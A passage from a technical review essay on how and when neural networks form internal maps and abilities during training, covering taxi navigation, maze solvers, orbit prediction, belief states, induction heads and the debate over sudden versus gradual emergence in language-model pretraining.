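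The intersection features may explain why the parts appear in this order. At step 1,500 the average angle between nearest neighbours is only 25 degrees, but 87 per cent of features are already closest to the average of their own legal-move group. The network apparently first sorts intersections by which moves they allow, then separates the members of each group. Part of the gap may also come from the method. The legal-move measure uses activations averaged over many visits, which removes most of the noise, whereas a real ride depends on every visit.

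To calculate lead times from the table, we define the onset of each measure as the step at which it reaches half its final value. For the compass, we measure improvement from 90 degrees. By this definition, rides begin to stay on the map at step 10,000. The last column of the next table gives the range of true leads that the checkpoint spacing allows. A negative number means the signal came after the behaviour.

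| Signal | Onset | Measured lead | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal compass | 700 | 9,300 | 800 to 9,800 |
| Legal-move sets | 1,500 | 8,500 | 0 to 9,300 |
| Teleportation edit works in most scenes | 3,000 | 7,000 | −1,500 to 8,500 |
| Probe predicts next intersection | 5,000 | 5,000 | −3,500 to 7,000 |
| Intersections decoded | 10,000 | 0 | −8,500 to 5,000 |

By this measure, the compass and the legal-move sets develop before behaviour does, while decoding develops at about the same time as behaviour. Decoding is probably slightly ahead, because at step 10,000 it has reached 71 per cent of its final value, compared with 51 per cent for rides that stay on the map and 38 per cent for detour rides.

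But these figures are sensitive to the choice of threshold. At step 10,000 the network scored 48.5 per cent on rides, just above half the final value, which is 47.5 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent for both measures, the onset of behaviour moves to step 45,000 and decoding's lead grows from zero to 35,000 steps. The early signals are less sensitive. With a threshold of 80 per cent for both, the measured lead of legal-move sets is 43,500 steps, and the true lead must be at least 8,500.

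The compass gives a long lead, but an alarm based on it would have given false warnings of the ability to handle detours. The networks trained on shortest paths, with and without traffic, also developed a compass, with errors of 25.8 and 23.2 degrees, but completed 0.0 and 0.2 per cent of detour rides. Decoding stayed low in these networks, at 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections, so an alarm based on decoding would correctly not have fired.

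However, both networks stayed on the map in over 70 per cent of ordinary test rides, more than their low decoding scores would suggest. The decoding method may partly explain the low scores. In a separate experiment on the network trained on plain shortest paths, a linear probe identified 92.3 per cent of positions, while the averaged features identified only 53.9 per cent. As with the colour probes on Othello boards, a low score may mean only that the researchers used the wrong readout.

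The evidence on timing comes from a single training run, so we don't know whether another run would show the same order or the same leads. Beckmann and colleagues measured behaviour at only seven of the twelve checkpoints, and at none between steps 1,500 and 10,000, when it changed most. Their table also omits the training loss, which might have provided the same warning with less effort.

They also used the finished network to choose the layer for each measure. Someone watching a live run could instead test every layer at each checkpoint, but couldn't simply copy the choice of layers from another network. The best layer for decoding was the 18th in the large network and the 40th in the small one, although both have 48 layers. All these measures require the true street map and the taxi's true position.

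### Signals that point the wrong way

The compression score reaches 0.404 at step 200, most of the way to its final 0.484, but only 1.8 per cent of rides stay on the map at that point. The score then falls to zero by step 1,500. Beckmann and colleagues explain that two routes can pass the test if the network gives both the same wrong continuations. A network that ignored its history entirely would treat both routes alike and could score perfectly. Their plot of the run leaves out the first three compression scores, including the one at step 200, though their table has them all. An alarm set at half the final score would have fired at step 200, almost 10,000 steps before the network could navigate even moderately well.

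Late in training, the results of two tests of the same knowledge move in opposite directions. Between steps 30,000 and 300,000, the probes' accuracy at predicting the next intersection rises from 72.4 to 82.6 per cent. The second test inserts an intersection feature and feeds the network a move. The right next intersection ranks among the top five for 59.3 per cent of streets at step 30,000, but for 32.2 per cent at step 300,000. The network's navigation improves over the same period, yet someone who saw only the second test would conclude that it was forgetting the streets.

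Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the inserted feature becomes a less natural input as training goes on. The test supplies only one past position, but the network normally uses several. They did not test this explanation, though other networks show the same mismatch. In one network trained to predict its own next activations as well as the next move, probes found the right next intersection 94.8 per cent of the time, while the insertion test put it among the top five for only 17.5 per cent of streets.

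Even the teleportation edit is misleading at the start of training. At step 50, when the researchers could decode almost no intersections, the edit produced the intended move 31 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13.6 per cent without an edit. Causal interventions, like probes, therefore need their own baseline at every checkpoint.

### A smooth curve and a phase transition

Beckmann and colleagues call the rise in decoding a smooth sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. A smooth curve can still be a phase transition if that means a change that takes up a small part of training. Legal-move sets fit this description best, rising from 2.5 to 86.8 per cent in 1,300 steps, or 0.4 per cent of the run. Decoding takes 28,500 steps, almost a tenth of the run, to rise from 8.8 to 95.1 per cent, so its rise is hard to call sudden.

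Theory shows how a perfectly smooth process can look abrupt. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training of networks whose layers only compute weighted sums. If such a network starts with very small parameters, the strength a of each pattern it learns follows

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

where s is the final strength, a₀ the starting strength and τ a constant that grows as the learning rate falls. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent always takes about 2.2τ/s. The wait before the halfway point depends on a₀, and is about 3.5τ/s if the pattern starts at a thousandth of its final strength and 6.9τ/s if it starts at a millionth. A smaller start therefore makes the same rise look more sudden. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gives the same curve and describes it as capable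 of a sharp transition from no learning to full learning.

Saxe and colleagues' curve is symmetrical, but the decoding curve takes longer over the second half of its rise. Linear interpolation between the checkpoints puts it at 10 per cent of its final value at about step 1,600, half at 6,500 and 90 per cent at 25,500. The rise from half to 90 per cent therefore takes almost four times as many steps as the rise from 10 per cent to half. On a logarithmic axis the two stretches are almost equal, since each covers roughly a fourfold increase in steps. The S shape therefore depends partly on how one plots training time.

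The result also depends on the 90 per cent pass mark. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the researchers could decode 80.4 per cent of intersections by step 3,000, compared with 21.8 per cent under the stricter rule. With no pass mark, the average accuracy of reading the taxi's position was 27 per cent at step 700, 51 per cent at step 1,500, 71 per cent at step 3,000 and 89 per cent at step 10,000. Average accuracy therefore rises early and then flattens, with no sudden jump when behaviour improves.

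The jump in behaviour may have a similar cause, because a ride stays on the map only if every move is legal. Suppose a ride has 60 moves, each with the same independent chance of being legal. Raising that chance from 94.5 to 98.8 per cent raises the share of rides that stay on the map from 3.3 to 48.5 per cent. An improvement of about four percentage points per move would therefore be enough to produce the whole change between steps 1,500 and 10,000.

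Unlike grokking, this change did not follow a long period of repeated training on the same examples. Each step used 256 sequences of up to 256 symbols, so by step 10,000 the network was at most 14 per cent of the way through its first pass over the data.

Barez and colleagues warn that a sharp change in an overall measure need not mean that any single component changed sharply. Conversely, the total over the Manhattan map's some 4,500 intersections could rise smoothly even if the network learned each one abruptly, provided it learned them at different times. Separate curves for each intersection, from closely spaced checkpoints, could show whether the network learned individual intersections abruptly or gradually.

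## Mazes, planetary orbits and hidden states

The timing evidence from the Manhattan map comes from one run on one task. Three smaller cases help show how general abrupt learning is: transformers that solve mazes, networks that predict planetary orbits, and networks that predict the output of a random process with hidden states.

### Walls in a maze

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) represents mazes as text. Each text lists, in random order, the pairs of neighbouring squares with an open passage between them. It then gives the start, the target and the shortest path, which the network has to produce.

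The smaller of the two transformers examined closely had about 1.2 million parameters and was trained only on corridors without forks. The larger had about 9.6 million and was trained on mazes with forks. On new 6-by-6 mazes with forks, the larger network gave the exact shortest path 82.4 per cent of the time and the smaller one 24.2 per cent.

The researchers then fitted a linear probe for each side of each square to predict whether there was a wall, using the activations at the last item before the path begins. In the larger network, the best probes were at layer 2 and got over 90 per cent of walls right. A fair baseline is 65 per cent, the score from guessing that only the outer walls exist. In a 6-by-6 maze where exactly one route joins any two squares, 24 of the 144 probes concern outer walls, which are always there, and 70 of the other 120 concern open passages, so that guess is right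 94 times.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also fitted these probes at checkpoints throughout training. In the larger network, wall decoding improved most in the same periods as maze solving, a change they describe as similar to grokking. The smaller network never formed a clear linear map. The probes therefore detected the larger network's change as it happened, and the study does not report any advance warning.

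The two networks may differ because of their mazes and training more than their size. In a corridor, the only real choice is which way to set off, so a map of the whole maze is of little use. The larger network made six passes over 5 million mazes, while the smaller one made a single pass over 3 million. The smaller network gave the exact path in only 38.3 per cent of corridor mazes, so it may have trained too little. When Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared many more networks, the very best had a map that linear probes could decode, but some others solved mazes well without one, and an alarm based on wall probes would have missed them.

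In a follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether such networks use their maps. They trained two new transformers of about 19 million parameters, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes. Some attention heads in the first layer copy the names of two connected squares to the semicolon that follows them in the text. With a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found features at these semicolons that represent individual connections. When they switched on the feature for a connection that the maze lacked, the network could draw a path through the wall.

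Switching connections on worked more reliably than switching them off. In one network, every attempt to switch a connection off failed, but only because the test mazes had more connections than that network could handle. The same network used two features for each connection, one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier edits along a single probe direction failed. Their results are good evidence that trained maze solvers use a map, but the results come from finished networks, not the ones Ivanitskiy's group followed through training.

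*TACIT* (2026) tracks the training loss of a different kind of maze solver, which draws the solution onto a picture of the maze. The loss falls in three phases over 100 epochs, with time constants of about 8, 25 and 80 epochs. It drops 30-fold in the first 25 epochs, mainly because the network learns to leave alone the 90 to 95 per cent of pixels that never change. The paper links the emergence of a world model to one of these phases. A loss curve is weak evidence of a world model, because a network can learn to preserve walls without representing which squares connect.

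### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, so 1 is perfect.)

They then trained the network further on a related quantity, the force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law this is

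F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up easily. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to describe the forces the network predicted. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the right law every time.

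*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the network receives positions. The original set-up divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gives every bin its own vector with random initial values, so nothing in the initial vectors indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86.

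That is a poor map. The bins run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), so their standard deviation is 28.9 units and the probe's typical error is √(1 − 0.86) × 28.9, or about 11 units. Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't calculate a force if it can't recover distances reliably. They concede that it might store a better map in nonlinear form. Its accurate predictions suggest that it had some more precise way of handling positions.

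To find out when a good linear map forms, they trained small transformers on a simpler task, predicting points along a wave. They varied the number of training tokens, D, from 6,400 to 102,400 and the number of bins, V, from 64 to 1,024. The error of the map closely followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the data alone multiplies the error by 2^(−1.15), or 0.45. Doubling the number of bins alone multiplies it by 2^(1.33), or 2.51. Doubling both gives

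2^(−1.15 + 1.33) = 2^(0.18) ≈ 1.13,

so the error rises by about 13 per cent. To keep the map equally good with twice as many bins, one needs about 2.2 times as much data.

The formula describes a smooth improvement. With 1,024 bins, it gives an R² of 0.78 for 6,400 tokens, 0.90 for 12,800 and 0.99 for 102,400. The error fell as the vectors grew to about 8 numbers each, then levelled off.

However, the formula doesn't extend to the original network. For 20 billion tokens and 7,000 bins, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues did find that the gains slow markedly with large amounts of data. With 7,000 bins, lengthening the vectors from 32 to 768 numbers helped little and may have hurt, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot.

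The formula also doesn't show when a map forms during training, since each point comes from a separate network and uses the best R² that network reached. With only 10,000 tokens, the map improved at first and then got worse as the network overfitted. If we count an onset only when a measure stays above its threshold, such a run may have no onset.

Liu and colleagues also trained networks that received the coordinates as plain numbers, so the networks didn't need to learn a map of positions. The physical quantities that probes could decode best then depended on how much of the orbit the network received. With 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's approach, because over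 a short time step the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus a correction proportional to the force. With a longer history, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

Liu and colleagues call the switch from one model to the other a phase transition, but it appears between networks with different history lengths, and intermediate lengths gave intermediate results. The networks with long histories also made more accurate predictions. Probing these networks only for forces would have missed the ellipse, much as colour probes missed the board in Othello-GPT. The evidence for both models comes only from probes.

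### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states, A, B and C. The process always emits 0 when it moves from A to B and 1 when it moves from B to C. When it moves from C back to A, it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability.

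The observer's **belief state** is the list of probabilities for A, B and C, given the symbols so far. If η is the current belief, written as a row of numbers, then after a new symbol x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of emitting x and moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

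Suppose the observer starts with a belief of one third for each state and then sees a 0. It came either from A, with weight 1/3, or from C, with weight 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The process is now in B with probability 2/3 or in A with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is 1, the process can't have been in A, so it was in B and has moved to C.

| Symbols seen | A | B | C | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
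|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but has a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A network that discarded this difference would predict the next symbol just as well, but would make worse predictions one step later.

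The process Mess3 has three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. All the beliefs an observer can reach form a pattern called the belief-state geometry, which for Mess3 is a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and found a linear map that turned its 64-dimensional activations into a close copy of the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs and fitted the map again, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

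In a second process, each pair of random bits is followed by their XOR. No single layer of the network represented the beliefs well, but a probe given all the layers at once recovered them. Someone who monitored one layer at a time would have missed this map.

### A gradual rise with most of the gain early

Shai and colleagues looked at a few checkpoints of the Mess3 network and reported that the fractal emerged gradually. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tracked ordinary neural networks at many points as they trained on another process. A single quantum bit could generate this process, but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states could. Riechers and colleagues also call the emergence gradual, yet the probe's error fell by more than 80 per cent in the first 20 to 40 epochs, and it fell fastest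 when the validation loss did.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) gives the most detailed time course, from 16 small transformers trained on Mess3 for 10 million steps, each with a different seed. After a short initial period, the probe's error fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of steps. The excess prediction loss (the loss above the lowest possible value) fell in much the same way.

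When error falls smoothly as a power law, most of the improvement can still come early in training. For example, if the error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the training step, it falls by 90 per cent between steps 1,000 and 100,000, which is only 1 per cent of a run of 10 million steps. On a linear axis this looks like a sudden drop, although the error changes little from one step to the next. The fast early fall that Riechers and colleagues measured may follow a power law like this.

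Farrugia-Roberts trained one network for 100 million steps, and its probe error eventually started to rise and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't represent the ideal beliefs exactly, so it may settle on a nearby approximation after passing even closer to the ideal, which would make the error fall and then rise. Farrugia-Roberts used this explanation to predict the levelling off before it appeared, but a simple version of the explanation doesn't match the measured curve.

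Mess3 is a weak test of whether a map gives early warning. Balcells, Lee and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) that its beliefs and correct next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent. Better predictions therefore almost guarantee better beliefs, so the two curves could hardly have moved far apart. The XOR process would be a better test because its beliefs contain information that the next-symbol probabilities don't.

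In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) looked for belief states in more realistic data. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged it, at every token, towards one of eight unrelated features arranged in a ring. The nudge stayed on the same feature 95 per cent of the time and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

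A linear probe recovered the ideal belief about the active feature with an R² of 0.49. A control network trained on text in which the nudge could jump to any of the other seven features reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising features and only a little from representing the ring. In a second test, which gives clearer evidence of the ring, Jerpelea averaged the activations for each feature and checked how well they fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best in the main network but ranked in the middle in both control networks. This extends belief tracking to natural-looking text, but Jerpelea ran no causal test and measured only finished networks, so the experiment doesn't show when the map formed.

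A map can also form after training has ended. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models long sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. The models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens of the prompt and then levelled off. Linear probes on the later tokens recovered beliefs about the hidden state with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with an unrelated one, predictions became much worse, so the models were using these beliefs. The parameters never changed, so comparing checkpoints could not have shown when these maps appeared.

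The "sharp phase transition" that Baumgartner and colleagues report in grid navigation occurs between layers of a trained network, so it is not an event in training either. When they erased all past directions at the input to an early layer, their random-walk network almost always failed to complete loops of four or more moves, but it always succeeded when they erased them at the input to layer 8 or later.

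### Why a map might form suddenly, slowly or not at all

Networks seem less likely to form a particular internal model when they can do their task without it. A corridor requires few decisions, so a network moving through one has little need for a map of the maze. Similarly, a network that can predict a planet's orbit by fitting an ellipse has little need to represent the forces involved.

Whether a network acquires its internal map suddenly or slowly may depend on how much of the map relies on shared parts. In the maze solvers that Spies and colleagues examined, a few attention heads handle all the connections. If such a head starts to work, many walls could become readable at once. The orbit network has to learn a separate vector for each of 7,000 bins, and each vector needs its own examples. Belief states can improve gradually, with each refinement making predictions slightly better. None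 of these studies tested this explanation.

The evidence for slow formation is also stronger than for sudden formation. Farrugia-Roberts found smooth improvement across 16 seeds with closely spaced measurements, whereas the sharp rise in wall decoding comes from a single network.

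## Sudden and gradual learning in language-model pretraining

The networks in the maze, orbit and hidden-state experiments each had one task, but a language model learns thousands of things at once during pretraining. In this long first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Because the loss averages over all these predictions, a single ability can appear within a short stretch of training without visibly changing the loss curve. One ability, which researchers understand unusually well, is general enough to change the curve visibly.

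### A copying circuit and a bump in the loss

An **induction head** is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a story mentions "Karolina Novak", and "Karolina" comes up again two pages later. The head then raises the probability of "Novak". If each name is a single token, the circuit works in two steps, in two different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Novak" now also records that "Karolina" came just before.
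2. At the second "Karolina", the induction head looks for an earlier position that records "Karolina" as its predecessor. It finds "Novak" and copies it to the output.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including names that never occurred together in training. It needs at least two layers of attention because the second step uses the result of the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored how well each attention head matched this pattern over the course of training. Induction heads formed within a narrow window, during which the loss curve also has a bump. Everywhere else on the curve, the loss falls more and more slowly. One-layer models don't have the bump. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, place this change about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training in large models.

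A new ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve, so a visible bump means that a great many predictions improved together. It appears while the circuit is forming, however, and gives no advance notice. (Researchers have also divided a small language model's training into stages with the local learning coefficient, a measure of loss-landscape geometry.)

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined how a small network learned to choose the right label from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained two of five possible labels. The network first learned to guess between those two, which gives a loss of ln 2 (0.69), compared with ln 5 (1.61) for guessing among all five. The loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

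The researchers measured each head's attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. This difference rose when the loss fell, so it too detected the change only as it happened. They also cut the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output. This lowered the trained network's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, but at earlier checkpoints those heads had helped to reduce the loss, so the induction circuit apparently replaced a cruder method.

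### The same ability at different steps

Much of the evidence on timing comes from Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 public checkpoints per run. The checkpoints fall at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

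One of their tests gives the model a string, then the same string without its last token, which the model must predict. They count the ability as learned at the first checkpoint where the right token is the most probable one. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to copy the string, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but models of the same size learned at very different steps depending on the random seed.

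In a single run, the probability of the right token stays very low and then jumps between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints after step 1,000 are 1,000 steps apart, so the jump takes at most 0.7 per cent of the run. They are too far apart to show whether it takes 1,000 steps or ten.

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what the model had lacked just before the jump. An attention head's output is a product SV, where S gives how much each position attends to every other and V holds the information to be fetched. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability, took a head's attention pattern S′, and substituted it for S in the preceding checkpoint, so that the head's output became S′V. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest effect recovered most of the missing probability. Two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention, one to a previous-token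 pattern and the other to a copying pattern.

This is good causal evidence that attention was the bottleneck and that the rest of the model was largely ready one checkpoint earlier. The test is somewhat biased towards success, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they were testing. The method also can't predict the ability before it appears, since the patterns come from a checkpoint that already has it.

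Three other abilities appeared just as abruptly: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and predicting that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the last ability, one attention head attended mostly to "John" before the jump and to "Mary" after it. All these abilities are simple, and the largest model is tiny by current standards.

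A model can acquire a single ability in several jumps. The same model learned to copy different strings at different training steps, so a score averaged over many strings would rise more gradually than the score for any one of them. The models do seem to copy different strings partly with the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 important heads for two strings had 23 per cent of their heads in common on average, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets.

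### Hidden progress on a loss plateau

Before a sudden drop, the loss often stays flat for a long time. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such a plateau in a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. The network received 16 numbers, x₁ to x₁₆, and had to output

y₁ = x₁ and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for the rest.

The network was trained on new examples at every step, so training and test loss were practically the same and this was not grokking. It soon learned to copy the first number, but its other answers stayed poor until the loss suddenly dropped.

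To answer correctly, the network has to attend to the one or two numbers that each output depends on. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on those positions. It rose gradually to about 0.8, with a clear increase between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved. Multiplying the attention at the right positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. A new network that started with a trained network's attention weights had no significant plateau, but starting with the trained embeddings or layer of neurons didn't help. These experiments are stronger causal evidence than the attempts to suppress or induce the general-purpose signals of grokking, because changing the measured quantity made the loss drop earlier or later, and the obvious alternatives had no such effect.

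Measuring this progress requires knowing where the network ought to attend, but a developer could track two other symptoms of the plateau without that knowledge. About 50 steps into training, roughly 80 per cent of neighbouring outputs were identical, and the activations at different output positions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Both figures started to fall while the loss was still almost flat. Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms early in the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models. However, a fall in these figures would show only that a model was leaving this early state, not which ability it was about to gain.

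A flat loss is also poor evidence that a network can't learn a task. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on rows of cells in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The plateau lasted longer with longer rows, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length.

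### Whether the scoring creates the jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden abilities are products of all-or-nothing scoring. The arithmetic is the same as for taxi rides that have to stay on the Manhattan map. If an answer has ten tokens, each with an independent probability p of being right, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

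| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (−ln p) | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

For a ten-token answer with independent errors, the exact-match score hardly changes as accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70 per cent, but it climbs from 11 to 90 per cent as accuracy per token rises from 80 to 99 per cent. This argument originally concerned models of different sizes, but it applies equally to successive checkpoints of one model.

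This explanation doesn't account for every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* notes that by Schaeffer's own count, 8 per cent of the most jump-like tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed a breakthrough. Baherwani and colleagues tested single-token answers, and the probability of that token still jumped even though there were no other token probabilities to multiply.

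Probability is a nonlinear scale too, though, so it can make gradual change look sudden. If a model's log-odds for the right token rise steadily from −4.6 to 4.6, the probability rises from 1 to 99 per cent, with most of the increase in the middle. The log-odds at closely spaced checkpoints would show how sudden the change is.

Another reply is to track performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy on some benchmarks stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a particular value, and that continuous scores show the same pattern. If this holds, developers who know the threshold from earlier models could use the loss as a warning that an ability is about to appear.

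Comparisons across seeds count against both the strong form of the scoring argument and a simple loss threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The researchers scored each answer by its highest loss on any token, a continuous measure, rather than by exact match. At many sizes, the networks still split into a cluster that did well and one that did poorly.

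The researchers repeated this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further, using 80 seeds, on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the data, one group of models scored close to zero and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The loss on the exam questions also split into clusters.

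This split mostly reflects whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, so it is weak evidence about sudden gains in knowledge. A test of English grammar, in which models turned statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions, gives stronger evidence. The training examples fitted two different rules. When a modest share of sentences favoured the correct rule, models trained with some random seeds followed it 80 to 100 per cent of the time, while models trained with other seeds almost never did.

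In contrast, the pretraining loss formed a single smooth cluster across 80 seeds. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ completely in a particular ability, and a loss threshold can't separate them.

Abrupt jumps at random times would produce such clusters. Suppose that each run jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at its own step, and that half the runs have jumped by step 50,000. At that step, half the runs are at 0 and half are at 100 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and it rises gradually as more runs jump. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite real data, because the average over seeds rises smoothly even though each run changes abruptly.

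### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

The same averaging happens inside a single model. Suppose that the loss falls from 3 to 2 over 100,000 steps, entirely because the model learns N separate skills. Each skill arrives instantly, at a random step, and lowers the loss by 1/N. On average, the loss then falls by 0.01 every 1,000 steps. The number of skills that arrive in such an interval varies, with a standard deviation of √(N × 0.01 × 0.99), which gives the ranges in the last column:

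| Number of skills | Drop per skill | Skills per 1,000 steps | Fall in loss per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 ± 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 ± 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.010 ± 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.0100 ± 0.0001 |

With ten skills, the loss curve is a staircase, with no change in most intervals. With 10,000, it is almost a straight line, although each skill is still learned in one step. Each skill then lowers the loss by 0.0001, a tenth of the ordinary variation between intervals, which is too little to identify a particular skill from the loss. Real loss curves fall fastest at the start. The same model reproduces this if the most useful skills tend to be learned first.

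The calculation assumes that the model learns the skills independently. When many predictions depend on one mechanism, they improve together and the loss curve bends, as it does when induction heads form.

Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), and Baherwani and colleagues regard their own results as support for it. They also observed the behavior it describes in a small model, a one-layer transformer that had to learn 16 rules, each of which computes one output bit from three input bits. The model's total loss fell in sharp drops that coincided with learning individual rules. The order in which it learned the rules changed with the random seed.

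Gradual learning would also produce a smooth loss curve, so such a curve is not evidence for sudden learning. Only separate measurements can distinguish sudden from gradual learning, as with the intersections of Manhattan.

### What probes can read during pretraining

Probes can supply such measurements for what a model represents. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports the closest thing in a language model to the Manhattan street map. It gave fully trained Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures and artworks, and used linear probes to recover coordinates and dates from the activations. Researchers could run the same probes on Pythia's public checkpoints, but no published study seems to have done so. Such a study would need plain word counts as a baseline.

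He and colleagues did follow a simpler kind of knowledge through pretraining. In the last step of a language model, each token v has its own row of numbers, w_v, and the model scores the token by multiplying that row with the final activations h:

score of v = h · w_v.

In Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, they fitted probes to these rows to predict whether a token belongs to each of 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. The categories come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Median accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 87 per cent. They counted a category as readable once its accuracy had risen by at least five percentage points and stayed there for three checkpoints. The median category became readable at step 256, less than 0.2 per cent of the way through training, and all 35 were readable by step 1,000.

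The controls move the estimated date slightly later, to step 512. Early in training, a probe that used only superficial properties, such as a token's frequency and length, predicted some categories well. Median accuracy beat that control only from step 512 onwards, so part of the signal at step 256 may have come from word frequency. By step 512, accuracy on 33 categories also beat 95 per cent of the results from shuffled labels and from random sets of similar tokens.

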